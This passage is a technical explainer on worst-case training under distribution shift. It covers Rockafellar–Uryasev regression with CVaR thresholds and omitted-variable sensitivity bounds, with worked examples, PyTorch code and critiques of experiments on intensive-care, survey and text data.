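At η = 0.9, for instance, CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of losses.

The worst target gives every outcome a weight of at least 1/Γ and gives the worst 1/(Γ+1) of them an additional Γ − 1/Γ. The additional weight multiplied by that share comes to 1 − 1/Γ. For a given input x, the worst-case risk is therefore

$$\Gamma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L\mid x]+(1-\Gamma^{-1})\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\eta(L\mid x),\qquad \eta=\frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma+1}.$$

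At a level of 2, this is half the average loss plus half the average of the worst third of losses. As the level rises, the average loss gets less weight and the CVaR term covers a smaller and worse set of outcomes.

The CVaR term still contains the unknown quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, faced the same difficulty in choosing investment portfolios, and found a way to calculate the quantile and minimise CVaR at the same time. It uses the formula

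$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\eta(L)=\min_a\Big\{a+\frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[(L-a)_+]\Big\}.$$

Raising a by a small amount adds that amount to the left-hand term and reduces the right-hand term by that amount times P(L > a)/(1 − η). The two effects cancel when a share 1 − η of the losses exceeds a, so the best a is the η-quantile of the losses.

With 1/(1 − η) = Γ + 1, substituting this formula into the worst-case risk gives the RU loss for a single example:

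$$L_{\mathrm{RU}}=\Gamma^{-1}L+(1-\Gamma^{-1})\,a+(\Gamma-\Gamma^{-1})(L-a)_+ .$$

The threshold becomes a function α(x), which the analyst fits together with the model f. Minimising the average RU loss on the source data over both functions gives the model with the lowest worst-case risk. At Γ = 1, the terms containing the threshold vanish and the method reduces to ordinary training. If the original loss is convex in the prediction, the RU loss is jointly convex in the prediction and the threshold.

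*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) uses the same CVaR step to choose treatments, with separate threshold functions for treated and untreated people.

### A check by hand

Suppose that a model's loss for people with certain features is 1, 2 or 6, with equal probability. The average is 3. At a level of 2, the worst third of outcomes gets weight 2 and the rest get weight 1/2, so the worst-case risk is

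$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot2+2\cdot6}{3}=4.5 .$$

With CVaR, the calculation is half of 3 plus half of 6, which is also 4.5. The RU loss has to agree at the best threshold. With a = 2, the losses of 1, 2 and 6 become

$$\tfrac12+1+0=1.5,\qquad 1+1+0=2,\qquad 3+1+1.5\cdot4=10,$$

and their average is again 4.5. Any threshold from 2 to 6 gives the same answer, because exactly one third of the losses lies above it. If the threshold is too low, at 1, or too high, at 7, the average RU loss is 5. A poorly fitted threshold function can therefore make the worst case look worse than it is, but apart from sampling error it can't make it look better.

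When losses take only a few values, the threshold can split a group of equal losses. At a level of 1.5, the worst 40% of outcomes consists of all the 6s and a fifth of the 2s. Their average, the CVaR, is 5.33, and the worst-case risk is 3.78. Averaging every loss at or above the quantile would give a CVaR of 4, which is too low. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to such cases, which arise in any finite sample. The RU loss with a = 2 gives the correct 3.78 without adjustment.

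The same arithmetic applies to a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If 10% of source patients with certain features die, a level of 2 allows the death rate for such patients at the target to be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Under log loss or squared error, the best cautious prediction is the permitted value closest to 50%, which here is 20%. Every patient with a source risk between 25% and 75% gets a prediction of exactly 50%, so a flexible model no longer ranks those patients against one another. A hospital that uses the score to decide whom to see first would lose useful information, even though a level of 2 looks modest.

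### Training the two networks

Sahoo and colleagues use one neural network for the model and another for the threshold function, and update both at every step. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the main loop needs only a few lines:

```python
# h: the model    alpha: the threshold network
# G: the sensitivity level, above 1
# r: density ratios, or 1 if the model is flexible
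L = loss(h(x), y)      # one loss per example
a = alpha(x)           # same shape as L
ru = L/G + (1 - 1/G)*a + (G - 1/G)*torch.relu(L - a)

optimizer.zero_grad()
(r * ru).mean().backward()
optimizer.step()       # updates both networks
```

The training code must compare each example's loss with its threshold, but PyTorch's standard loss functions return the batch average unless the programmer requests individual losses. The losses and thresholds must also have the same shape. If one is a flat list of n numbers and the other is a column of n numbers, PyTorch compares every loss with every threshold and gives no warning.

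In training the model, an example has weight Γ if its loss is above its threshold and 1/Γ otherwise. A loss above the threshold also raises the threshold, while a loss below it lowers the threshold by a smaller amount. These changes balance when a fraction 1/(Γ+1) of losses are above their thresholds, which gives a simple check on a trained model. With Γ = 4, about 20% of new source examples should have losses above their thresholds, both overall and within any large recorded group. If the share is 35% for older patients and 5% for younger ones, the threshold network has not learned how losses vary with age.

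In the experiments on real data, the threshold network had one hidden layer of 64 units. The prediction network had two such layers, except where the researchers wanted a linear model. They trained the networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, for at most 20 passes through the data. After each pass they computed the RU loss on held-out source data, and they kept the version with the lowest loss. This early stopping matters because a large network can fit its training data so closely that reweighting the data makes no difference.

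The validation score should be the RU loss at the Γ used in training, since the ordinary loss would favour a less conservative model. This score can't be used to choose Γ, however. Worst-case risk never falls as Γ rises, so choosing the Γ with the lowest score would always give Γ = 1.

For a model too simple to treat each input separately, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, the analyst must also multiply each example's RU loss by its density ratio (r in the code). The threshold function should remain flexible even if the model is simple, because the quantile of a linear model's losses needn't be a linear function of the inputs.

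Replacing α(x) with a single number for all inputs gives a variant that Sahoo and colleagues call unconditional RU regression. It corresponds to the joint limit, and in the two-group example it applied caution only to the group with larger outcomes.

### What the convergence theory covers

Sahoo and colleagues prove that the method converges to the right model as the source data grow. Their theorem assumes inputs and outcomes are bounded. The loss must depend only on the difference between outcome and prediction and curve upwards everywhere, as squared error does. For every input, outcomes must have a continuous distribution with no gaps. The input density must never be close to zero, and the best cautious model must be a smooth function of the inputs.

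Under these conditions, exactly one pair of functions minimises the expected RU loss, and its threshold function is the quantile derived above. With n examples, d inputs and a smoothness of p (roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function), the error in estimating the pair shrinks at the rate

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{p/(2p+d)} .$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate for ordinary regression under the same smoothness assumption, so training for the worst case needs nearly the same order of data. But the rate is slow when there are many inputs. With 20 inputs and a smoothness of 2, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data with either method.

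The proof covers models built from polynomials or splines, with more terms as the data grow. It doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes or the neural networks used in the experiments, which were trained with Adam and early stopping. It also takes Γ as given.

### A simulation with a hidden trait

An earlier draft of the paper includes a simulation in which the right answer is known. Each case has one recorded input and a hidden trait that greatly raises the outcome. The trait is present in 20% of source cases. Sahoo and colleagues trained on 7,000 cases and tested on targets where 10% to 90% of cases had the trait. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over six runs.

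| Training method | 10% have the trait | 20% (as in the source) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.9 | 10.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| RU regression, Γ = 2 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| RU regression, Γ = 4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| RU regression, Γ = 8 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| RU regression, Γ = 16 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 18.1 |
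| Ordinary training on target data | 6.3 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 6.3 |

The learned thresholds closely matched the true quantiles, so these figures reflect the objective rather than a failure to optimise it. A level of 16 cut the error by almost half at the 90% target but almost doubled it at the 10% target.

Whether the uncertainty set contained the target did not reliably predict whether the method helped. In the 90% target, cases without the trait fall from 80% to 10%, an eightfold change, so the set contains that target only at levels of about 8 or higher. Most of the improvement had already occurred by a level of 4. A level of 2 is enough to include the 10% target, yet the error there rose from 6.9 to 10.1. The trait had become rarer in that target, while training against the worst case prepared the model for it to become more common.

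The errors hardly changed between levels 8 and 16. By then the predictions resembled those of a model trained on a target where half the cases have the trait. This is a reasonable compromise if the share is unknown, but it adds considerable error if the share is 10% or 90%, when a model trained on the target would have an error of 6.3.

### Length of stay in intensive care

For a more realistic test, Sahoo and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their data covered 19,571 patients who stayed up to ten days. The model predicted length of stay from 20 measurements and demographic details recorded in the first 24 hours, with squared error as the loss.

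The original patients were the target. The researchers made two biased sources by resampling the 7,045 training patients and 4,697 validation patients according to how common their length of stay was. The first source exaggerated the original pattern and the second reversed it. If a two-day stay was four times as common as a six-day stay in the original data, it became about 16 times as common in the first source and a quarter as common in the second. The training methods had no access to the resampling weights. The remaining 7,829 patients were the test set.

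The researchers tried levels of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For both sources, target error fell and source error rose as the level increased. Unconditional RU regression reduced target error only modestly and barely changed source error. The researchers suspect that it gave extra weight to patients whose stays no model could predict well, so its predictions for everyone else changed little.

The experiment supports the method for the kind of shift it assumes, and the method helped whether the source had too few unusual stays or too many. But the test was favourable because the researchers created the shift by selecting on the outcome and changed nothing else. Real hospitals also differ in discharge policy and treatment, and those differences may not resemble selection on length of stay.

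### From an online survey to a telephone survey

The other experiment used a naturally occurring shift between two surveys. The Household Pulse Survey, an online survey by the US Census Bureau, has a response rate of 2% to 10%, compared with 44% for the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Earlier research had found that a model trained on the online survey gave higher estimates of mental illness than one trained on the telephone survey. Sahoo and colleagues took the 1,121,213 online responses from 2021 as the source and the 423,807 telephone responses from the same year as the target.

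The model predicted a person's score on the PHQ-4, a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression with scores from 0 to 12. Its 44 inputs included age, income, education, insurance and facts about the person's home state, such as its unemployment rate. The researchers trained on 403,636 online responses, used 269,091 for validation and kept 448,486 to measure source error.

The 2021 telephone survey didn't include the PHQ-4, so the researchers imputed every target score from the survey's measure of recent anxiety and depression, using a formula fitted to 2018 respondents from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio who had answered both sets of questions. Any error in the conversion looks like a difference between the two populations. People may also describe their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a web form. The measured gap therefore includes differences in measurement as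 well as selection bias, so reductions in it are weaker evidence about selection than they first appear.

In every version of RU regression, target error fell as the level rose from 1, then increased at higher levels, for reasons a later section explains. Source error increased throughout. An ensemble of decision trees trained in the ordinary way did about as well on the target as the ordinary linear model and neural network, so changing the kind of model would not have achieved the same improvement.

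With a linear model, RU regression with density ratios had a lower target error than the unconditional variant at every level. RU regression without density ratios was a close second, although it has no theoretical guarantee for a linear model. This suggests that much of the benefit came from letting the threshold vary between people. With a neural network, the versions with and without density ratios performed about equally well, as theory predicts for a flexible model, and both did better than the unconditional variant. The density ratios were approximate because the researchers estimated them from only age group, gender, education, income and ethnicity.

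The choice of loss function may also have influenced the result. Sahoo and colleagues used the Poisson loss, which is common for counts, in its short form:

$$L=e^{h}-hY .$$

Here Y is the actual score and e^h is the predicted score. The full formula also includes log(Y!), which ordinary training can omit because it doesn't depend on the model. The omission matters in RU regression because it compares the losses of people with different outcomes. Without log(Y!), a predicted score of 3 gives a loss of 3.0 for someone who scores 0 and −6.9 for someone who scores 9. Including log(Y!) raises the second loss to 5.9.

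When the predicted score is above 1, the short form therefore treats the healthiest people as the worst case, and the method lowers its predictions. If the online survey does overstate mental illness, lowering them happens to be the right correction. With the full formula, people with the highest scores would have the largest losses, and the same Γ might have raised the predictions. Anyone who uses RU regression with such a loss should check which outcomes it ranks as worst before choosing Γ.

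## Training against omitted variables of limited strength

The selection-bias limit applies to every outcome, so a single rare outcome that is ten times as common at the target requires a Γ of at least 10. Lin and colleagues' omitted-variable limits instead apply to averages over the whole source distribution.

The mathematics comes from *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the bias that unrecorded variables cause in estimates of causal effects. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) used two parts of this bound, under the names fidelity and overlap, to judge estimates of how a text affects its readers. The 2026 method turns the bound into a training objective.

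### Long and short models

As before, X is everything the model can see and U is whatever else matters. The method uses two functions of the inputs. One predicts the loss, and the other is the density ratio. Each has a short version, which uses X alone, and a long version, which also uses U:

$$g(X)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid X],\qquad g(X,U)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid X,U],$$

$$w(X)=\frac{q(X)}{p(X)},\qquad w(X,U)=\frac{q(X,U)}{p(X,U)}.$$

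The analyst can estimate the short versions from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but not the long versions, because nobody recorded U.

The theory assumes that cases with the same X and U have the same expected loss in the source and the target. This is a weak assumption, since U can include whatever would make it true. The theory also requires overlap for every combination of X and U, not just for X. That is a stronger requirement, and one of the experiments below probably violates it.

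### From two prediction errors to a bound

The target error is the source average of w(X,U) g(X,U). If the short models are correct, the doubly robust estimate is the source average of w(X) g(X). The long and short versions differ by

$$\Delta g=g(X,U)-g(X),\qquad \Delta w=w(X,U)-w(X).$$

For any given X, both differences average to zero over the source, because each short version is the average of its long version. When we multiply out (g(X) + Δg)(w(X) + Δw) and take the average, the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

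$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-L_{\text{short}}=\mathbb{E}_P[\Delta g\,\Delta w],$$

where L_short is the short doubly robust estimate. Omitted variables make this estimate too optimistic only if the cases they make harder are also, on the whole, the cases they make more common at the target.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the root mean squares:

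$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\Delta g\,\Delta w]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\Delta g)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\Delta w)^2]} .$$

Neither root mean square is observable. Chernozhukov and colleagues write each as an unknown multiple of something the data do show:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(\Delta g)^2]=C_Y^2\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-g(X))^2],$$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(\Delta w)^2]=C_D^2\nu^2,\qquad \nu^2=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2].$$

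With ρ as the correlation between Δg and Δw, the gap is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-L_{\text{short}}=\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

| Factor | Meaning | Possible values | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from X | 0 or more | Yes |
| ν | Root mean square of the density ratios, equal to 1 if the mix of inputs doesn't change | 1 or more | Yes |
| C_Y | Its square is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that U would explain | 0 to 1 | No |
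| C_D | Its square is the proportional rise in the mean squared density ratio when U is added | 0 or more | No |
| ρ | Correlation between what U adds to the loss prediction and what it adds to the density ratio | −1 to 1 | No |

In the hospital example, the expected loss of an older patient rises from 0.30 to 0.60 if the patient is frail and falls to 0.20 if not. The mean square of Δg over all source patients is 0.015. If σ² is 0.06, then C_Y² is 0.25 and C_Y is 0.5.

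The short density ratio for older patients is 1.6. When half of the target's older patients are frail, the long ratio is 3.2 for frail patients and 1.07 for robust ones. With ν² at 1.36, this gives a C_D of 0.56. The correlation is 1, because frailty raises both quantities in the same people. The product of the three unknown factors is 0.28. Multiplying it by σν (about 0.286) gives 0.08, which is the whole gap between the reweighted estimate of 0.26 and the target error of 0.34.

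In practice the analyst chooses upper limits for the unknown factors. Call the product of those limits k. It is the sensitivity level, and the upper bound on target error is

$$L_{\text{short}}+k\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

For example, if the doubly robust estimate is 0.40, σ is 0.5, ν² is 1.2 and k is 0.2, the bound is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.095, or about 0.51.

### How the factors relate to a worst-case ratio

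Suppose omitted variables can change the density ratio of any case by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. Then

$$C_D^2\le\frac{(\Gamma-1)^2}{\Gamma},$$

so C_D is at most 0.71 at a Γ of 2 and at most 1.5 at a Γ of 4. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for the average odds of treatment under Tan's model.

A small C_D doesn't imply a small Γ. A target hospital with no frail older patients has the same C_D of 0.56 as the one where half are frail, but no finite Γ covers it because the trait vanishes completely. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, a normally distributed trait slightly affects who gets treated. The worst-case odds ratio is infinite because a few people have extreme values of the trait, but C_D is only about 0.07 when estimating the effect on treated people.

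Limits on averages have a drawback too, because the bound may allow for errors that no target could produce. In the hospital example, a k of 1 gives a bound of 0.55, but the target error can't exceed 0.50 even if every older patient is frail. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the bound is attainable in some models with normally distributed residuals and note that it may be too wide when outcomes are bounded. They suggest capping it at the largest value possible without any assumptions.

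The estimate of ν also needs care. The obvious choice is the average squared density ratio, but Chernozhukov and colleagues use a form that is less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated ratios ŵ. For distribution shift it becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat w(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w(X)^2]=\nu^2-\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))^2\big].$$

Bad density ratios therefore make this version of ν² too small, which makes the bound too lenient. Very bad ones make ν² negative. Lin and colleagues obtained a large negative value with one text lexicon in their experiment on mathematics problems, which they took as a possible sign of very poor overlap.

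### The objective as printed and as used

The objective printed in Lin and colleagues' paper needs correction before anyone implements it. It adds the product of the factors to the *long* doubly robust loss, which can't be computed without U and already equals the target error, so there is nothing to add. Chernozhukov and colleagues start from the short estimate instead. Lin and colleagues evidently did the same in their experiments, because they say a product of zero gives the ordinary doubly robust baseline.

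The paper also defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the derivation requires the unsquared correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, the printed definition gives 0.25 and halves the allowance for hidden shift. This affects anyone who calculates k from separate estimates of its factors, but not an analyst who varies k as a whole, as Lin and colleagues did in training.

The bound equals the worst-case risk only if some permitted target reaches the limits on all the factors at once. Otherwise it is an upper limit, although the paper presents it as exact. C_Y and ρ also depend on the model being trained, because they describe that model's losses. Lin and colleagues take the largest value of each over all candidate models, and one model may have the largest C_Y while another has the largest ρ. The guarantee still holds, but training may be more cautious than the chosen limits require.

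With the short loss in place, the objective is

$$\min_f\; L_{\text{short}}(f)+k\,\sigma(f)\,\nu .$$

The penalty favours models whose losses are predictable from the inputs. It resembles the standard-deviation penalty of a small χ² ball, but it excludes variation in loss that the recorded inputs explain. Like RU regression, the method limits the shift conditional on the inputs, but it sets one limit for the whole population, so the worst case can concentrate on the inputs where losses are least predictable.

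### Predicting labels instead of losses

The general objective is awkward to optimise. The function g has to predict the losses of a model that changes at every training step. Lin and colleagues avoid this for generalised linear losses, a family that includes squared error and log loss. Up to a term that doesn't involve the model, these have the form

$$\ell=b(f(X))-Y f(X).$$

For regression, f is the prediction and b(f) is f²/2. For yes-or-no outcomes, f is the predicted log-odds and b(f) is log(1 + e^f). The label appears only in the product Y f(X), so g can predict the label and the model's output can move into the density-ratio factor. The objective becomes

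$$\mathbb{E}_Q[b(f(X))-f(X)g(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)f(X)(Y-g(X))]+k\,\sigma\,\nu(f),$$

$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(Y-g(X))^2],\qquad \nu(f)^2=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2f(X)^2].$$

Now σ stays fixed during training and ν changes with the model. C_Y is easier to interpret in this form because it concerns how well U would predict the label, but C_D and ρ depend on the model's outputs.

For regression, the calculation is short:

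```python
# fP, fQ: model outputs on source and target inputs
# gP, gQ: labels predicted by the short model g
# w: density ratios for source inputs    k: sensitivity level
dr = (fQ**2/2 - fQ*gQ).mean() - (w*fP*(y - gP)).mean()
sigma = ((y - gP)**2).mean().sqrt()
nu = ((w*fP)**2).mean().add(1e-8).sqrt()
objective = dr + k*sigma*nu
```

The small constant avoids an undefined gradient when every output is zero. The square root applies to an average over the whole dataset, so small batches give a biased estimate of the penalty, whereas the RU loss is a simple average over examples. Lin and colleagues trained linear models with a general-purpose SciPy optimiser.

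Their paper omits the square in the formula for ν² in this version. An appendix also gives a regression loss twice as large as the one above. Using the doubled loss without also doubling the penalty halves the intended effect of a given k.

### Shrinkage towards zero

Apart from the constant factors, the new penalty is a weighted root mean square of the model's outputs. It pulls them towards zero, as ridge regression does by penalising squared coefficients. The simplest case is a model that makes the same prediction c for everyone. Suppose that the source labels have mean 0.5, that σ is 1 and that the mix of inputs doesn't change. The objective is then

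$$\tfrac12c^2-0.5\,c+k|c| .$$

For positive c, the derivative is c − 0.5 + k, so the best prediction is 0.5 − k until k reaches 0.5, and zero for larger k. Lin and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their formula.

A linear regression behaves much the same way. With unlimited data and no change in the mix of inputs, the penalty multiplies all the coefficients, including the intercept, by

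$$1-\frac{k\sigma}{m},$$

where m is the root mean square of the predictions from ordinary training. Once kσ reaches m, every prediction is zero. Below that point, the cautious model ranks cases in exactly the same order as the ordinary one. When the mix of inputs does change, the penalty also gives more weight to outputs for inputs that are common at the target, and the shrinkage is no longer uniform.

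It may seem odd that zero should be a safe prediction for a label whose average is 0.5. The reason lies in the term that the generalised linear form leaves out. For squared error,

$$\tfrac12f^2-Yf=\tfrac12(Y-f)^2-\tfrac12Y^2 .$$

Lin and colleagues drop the ½Y² term because it doesn't depend on the model. This is harmless when the target distribution is fixed, but in worst-case training the choice of target affects Y² too. Without the term, the objective measures how much worse the model could do than one that always predicts zero. Always predicting zero scores zero on this measure for every target, so it is the best choice under this objective once k is large enough. Sahoo and colleagues' shortened Poisson loss created a similar problem in the survey experiment.

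The general objective, which keeps the full loss, gives a different cautious prediction even in this very simple case. If the labels are normally distributed, its best constant prediction stays at 0.5 at every level, because moving away from the mean raises both the average loss and its spread.

For regression, the analyst can control this behaviour by subtracting a number a from every label before training and adding it back to the predictions. The model then falls back to a rather than to zero. The source mean is a natural choice for a when there is no reason to expect the target's labels to be lower or higher. Log loss for yes-or-no outcomes does not leave out such a term. With log loss, an output of zero means a probability of 50%, which gives the same loss whichever outcome occurs.

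### Three text datasets

Lin and colleagues tested the training method on three shifts between text datasets. They compared it with training on the short doubly robust loss and with training without adjustment for shift. The main models were linear, and g and w were small neural networks trained on a reserved 30% of the training data.

In the first experiment, the source was Amazon reviews of musical instruments and the target was reviews of office products. The researchers scored each review with LIWC, which counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. They made an artificial label from the 10 scores that best predicted how many customers had voted the review helpful. In each of 100 runs, they hid a random selection of these scores from the model. Because they knew which scores were hidden, they could calculate the true sensitivity parameters and train with them.

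The method's advantage over doubly robust training grew with the true strength of the omitted variables. This is the best evidence that the method works when the level is right. But all 100 runs used the same source, target and label, so they test many omissions under only one shift.

The second experiment used EmoBank, a collection of sentences that annotators rated from negative to positive on a five-point scale. The source contained sentences whose writers meant to sound positive, and the target contained sentences whose writers meant to sound negative. The label was how positive each sentence seemed to annotators. In the third experiment, the model learned to recognise hate speech in comments from Reddit and was tested on comments from Gab, another social media site.

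The true strength of the omitted variables was unknown in these two experiments. In each, the researchers tried 11 values of k within a range they benchmarked using a richer representation of the text. Target error was lowest at a k of about 0.8 for EmoBank and about 0.06 for hate speech, and rose again at higher values.

A level of 0.8 is high. Since neither C_Y nor ρ can exceed 1, C_D must be at least 0.8, so the omitted variables raise the mean squared density ratio by at least 64%. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, adds to people's savings. In their main scenario for unrecorded differences between employers, the product of C_Y, ρ and C_D is about 0.035. Even that allows a bias of $4,196 in an estimated effect of $9,002.

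### Does the best level measure the hidden shift?

Lin and colleagues infer from the two best levels that a large part of the shift is hidden in EmoBank and much less in the hate speech data. They suggest that the text representation may already capture most of the difference between Reddit and Gab, or that the two sites may not differ much, because the Reddit comments came from communities expected to have users similar to Gab's. These explanations are plausible, but the best level also depends on whether shrinkage happens to help.

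In the earlier constant-prediction example, the source mean is 0.5. If omitted variables lower the target mean to 0.2, the best k is 0.3, which equals the strength of the hidden shift. If they raise the target mean to 0.8, the hidden shift is just as strong, but the best k is zero because any shrinkage moves the prediction away from the target mean.

The shift in the EmoBank experiment favours shrinking predictions towards zero. The ratings are positive, and sentences meant to sound negative will tend to get lower ones. On the original scale, shrinking lowers the predictions, as this target requires. For example, if an ordinary prediction is 3 and σ is 0.5, a k of 0.8 lowers a constant prediction to 2.6. The paper doesn't mention centring the ratings, and if they weren't centred, much of the improvement could come from this effect.

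Shrinkage can also help for reasons unrelated to omitted variables. A model fitted to limited data often makes predictions that are too extreme, and density-ratio weights make its estimates noisier. Any penalty on large outputs may therefore reduce target error, even if the recorded inputs capture the whole shift.

Ordinary ridge regression can reduce error under a changed relation between inputs and labels too. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) describes a simulation in which the true coefficients of a linear model gradually rotate away from those in the training data. Larger ridge penalties gave lower error on the shifted data. The geometry explains why. With independent standard normal inputs, coefficients of total length 1 and a rotation of angle α, multiplying the original model's predictions by s gives an expected squared error of

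$$1-2s\cos\alpha+s^2 .$$

For a rotation α of up to 90 degrees, the best multiplier is cos α. At 60 degrees, halving every prediction cuts the error from 1 to 0.75. Beyond 90 degrees, the best prediction is zero, and more shrinkage can't reduce the error further. This fits the finding in *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) that even the best ridge penalty fails under a strong enough change, no matter how much data there is.

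However, a stronger shift doesn't always require a larger penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), which studies changes in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels, reports that the best penalty is typically smaller under shift than without it. The size of the best penalty is therefore a poor measure of the shift's strength.

The experiments can't separate these explanations, because Lin and colleagues report no ridge or similar penalty on either baseline. A fairer comparison would add an ordinary ridge penalty to the doubly robust loss and try 11 strengths on the target. If ridge did as well, the gain would be due to shrinkage in general. It would also help to reverse the EmoBank experiment, training on the negative sentences and testing on the positive ones. The omitted variable would be the same, but shrinkage towards zero would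 push predictions the wrong way. If the best level fell to nearly zero, it would reflect the direction of the shift as much as the strength of the omitted variable.

The two datasets' best levels are also hard to compare because the same k affects different kinds of label differently. Suppose that 20% of source comments are hate speech and the model predicts the same probability for all of them. At a k of 0.06 that probability rises from 20% to 22.4%, and at 0.75 or above it is 50%, so the prediction is useless. A regression whose predictions are far from zero can still be useful at a much larger k. This could account for some of the difference between 0.8 and 0.06.

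A further problem with EmoBank is that the researchers split the data by the obvious omitted variable, the writer's intention. If the two parts share no values of it, as the description suggests, the source contains no examples of the intentions found in the target, so the overlap assumption fails and C_D is infinite. The theory can still apply if U is something else, such as the annotators' impression of the sentence, but then 0.8 can't be read as the strength of the writer's intention.

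### A bound without a sensitivity level

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, take a different approach to hidden confounding. They consider a model that predicts how everyone in a population would do under a treatment, trained only on those who received it. With T = 1 for treated people and p as their share of the population, the expected loss over everyone is at most

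$$\mathbb{E}[w(X)\,\ell\mid T=1]+\lambda\Delta+\frac{s^2}{4\lambda},\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(w(X)\frac{\Pr(T=1\mid X,U)}{p}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the loss in the whole population, and λ is any positive number. With the best λ, the allowance is s√Δ, which is again the spread of the losses multiplied by the size of the shift.

The analyst doesn't have to guess Δ. Because the data show who was treated, Csillag and colleagues can bound it from above using the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted treatment probabilities:

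$$\Delta\le\frac{2}{p^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)^2(\hat\pi(X)-T)^2\big]+2D,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{w(X)T}{p}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

where π̂ is any model of the treatment probabilities. This holds even if unrecorded traits strongly influenced who got the treatment.

Avoiding a sensitivity level makes the bound wide. In a randomised trial that treats half the participants, there is no confounding and Δ is zero, but with equal weights the formula gives 4. The allowance is then two standard deviations of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5, so the allowance can reach 1 and the bound may be uninformative. Csillag and colleagues acknowledge that this version is looser, but report that it was tight enough in their experiments to help choose between models.

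D alone gives a tighter limit, because Δ never exceeds D. The expression inside Δ is the average of the expression inside D among people with the same X and U, and the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. In the randomised trial D is 1, so the tighter limit halves the allowance.

Csillag and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, which adds terms for the amount of data and the flexibility of the models. In that version, the allowance for hidden confounding is the same for every model, so minimising the bound doesn't shrink predictions. The approach suits cases where the labelled people are a known part of the deployment population, such as the patients a doctor chose to test out of everyone admitted. It doesn't cover moving a model to another hospital, because the source data contain none of that hospital's patients.

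## Why target error can fall and then rise as the objective grows more pessimistic

Target error fell and then rose as the objective grew more pessimistic in Sahoo and colleagues' health survey and in both of Lin and colleagues' experiments with naturally occurring text labels. A made-up example with only one number to predict shows the same pattern.

Suppose that 80% of source patients with certain recorded features recover. The model gives all of them the same predicted probability c, and its loss is squared error. The analyst limits the label density ratios to between 1/Γ and Γ. If q is the recovery rate at the target, then q/0.8 and (1 − q)/0.2 must both lie within those limits. The target error is

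$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(Y-c)^2]=q(1-q)+(c-q)^2 .$$

No prediction can reduce the q(1 − q) term, so (c − q)² is the excess error. The best cautious prediction is again the permitted rate closest to 50%, which is 1 − 0.2Γ for Γ up to 2.5.

| Level Γ | Permitted recovery rates | Cautious prediction | Excess error if the target rate is 0.7 | Excess error if the target rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
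| 1.5 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 to 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the recovery rate drops to 0.7, a pessimism level of 1.5 removes the excess error completely. A level of 2 does no better than ordinary training, and a level of 2.5 has four times the excess error of ordinary training. If the rate rises to 0.9 instead, any pessimism increases the error. Both shifts move the rate by 0.1, but the method protects only against shifts towards 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

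The more the rate drops, the less precisely the level has to be chosen. If the rate falls to 0.65 or lower, no level does worse than ordinary training, because the cautious prediction never goes below 0.5.

As in the hidden-trait simulation, covering the true target doesn't guarantee an improvement. The lowest level that permits a recovery rate of 0.9 is 2. At that level, the cautious model has a lower worst-case risk than the ordinary model (0.24 compared with 0.28). But when the recovery rate is 0.9, the cautious model has the higher error (0.18 compared with 0.10).

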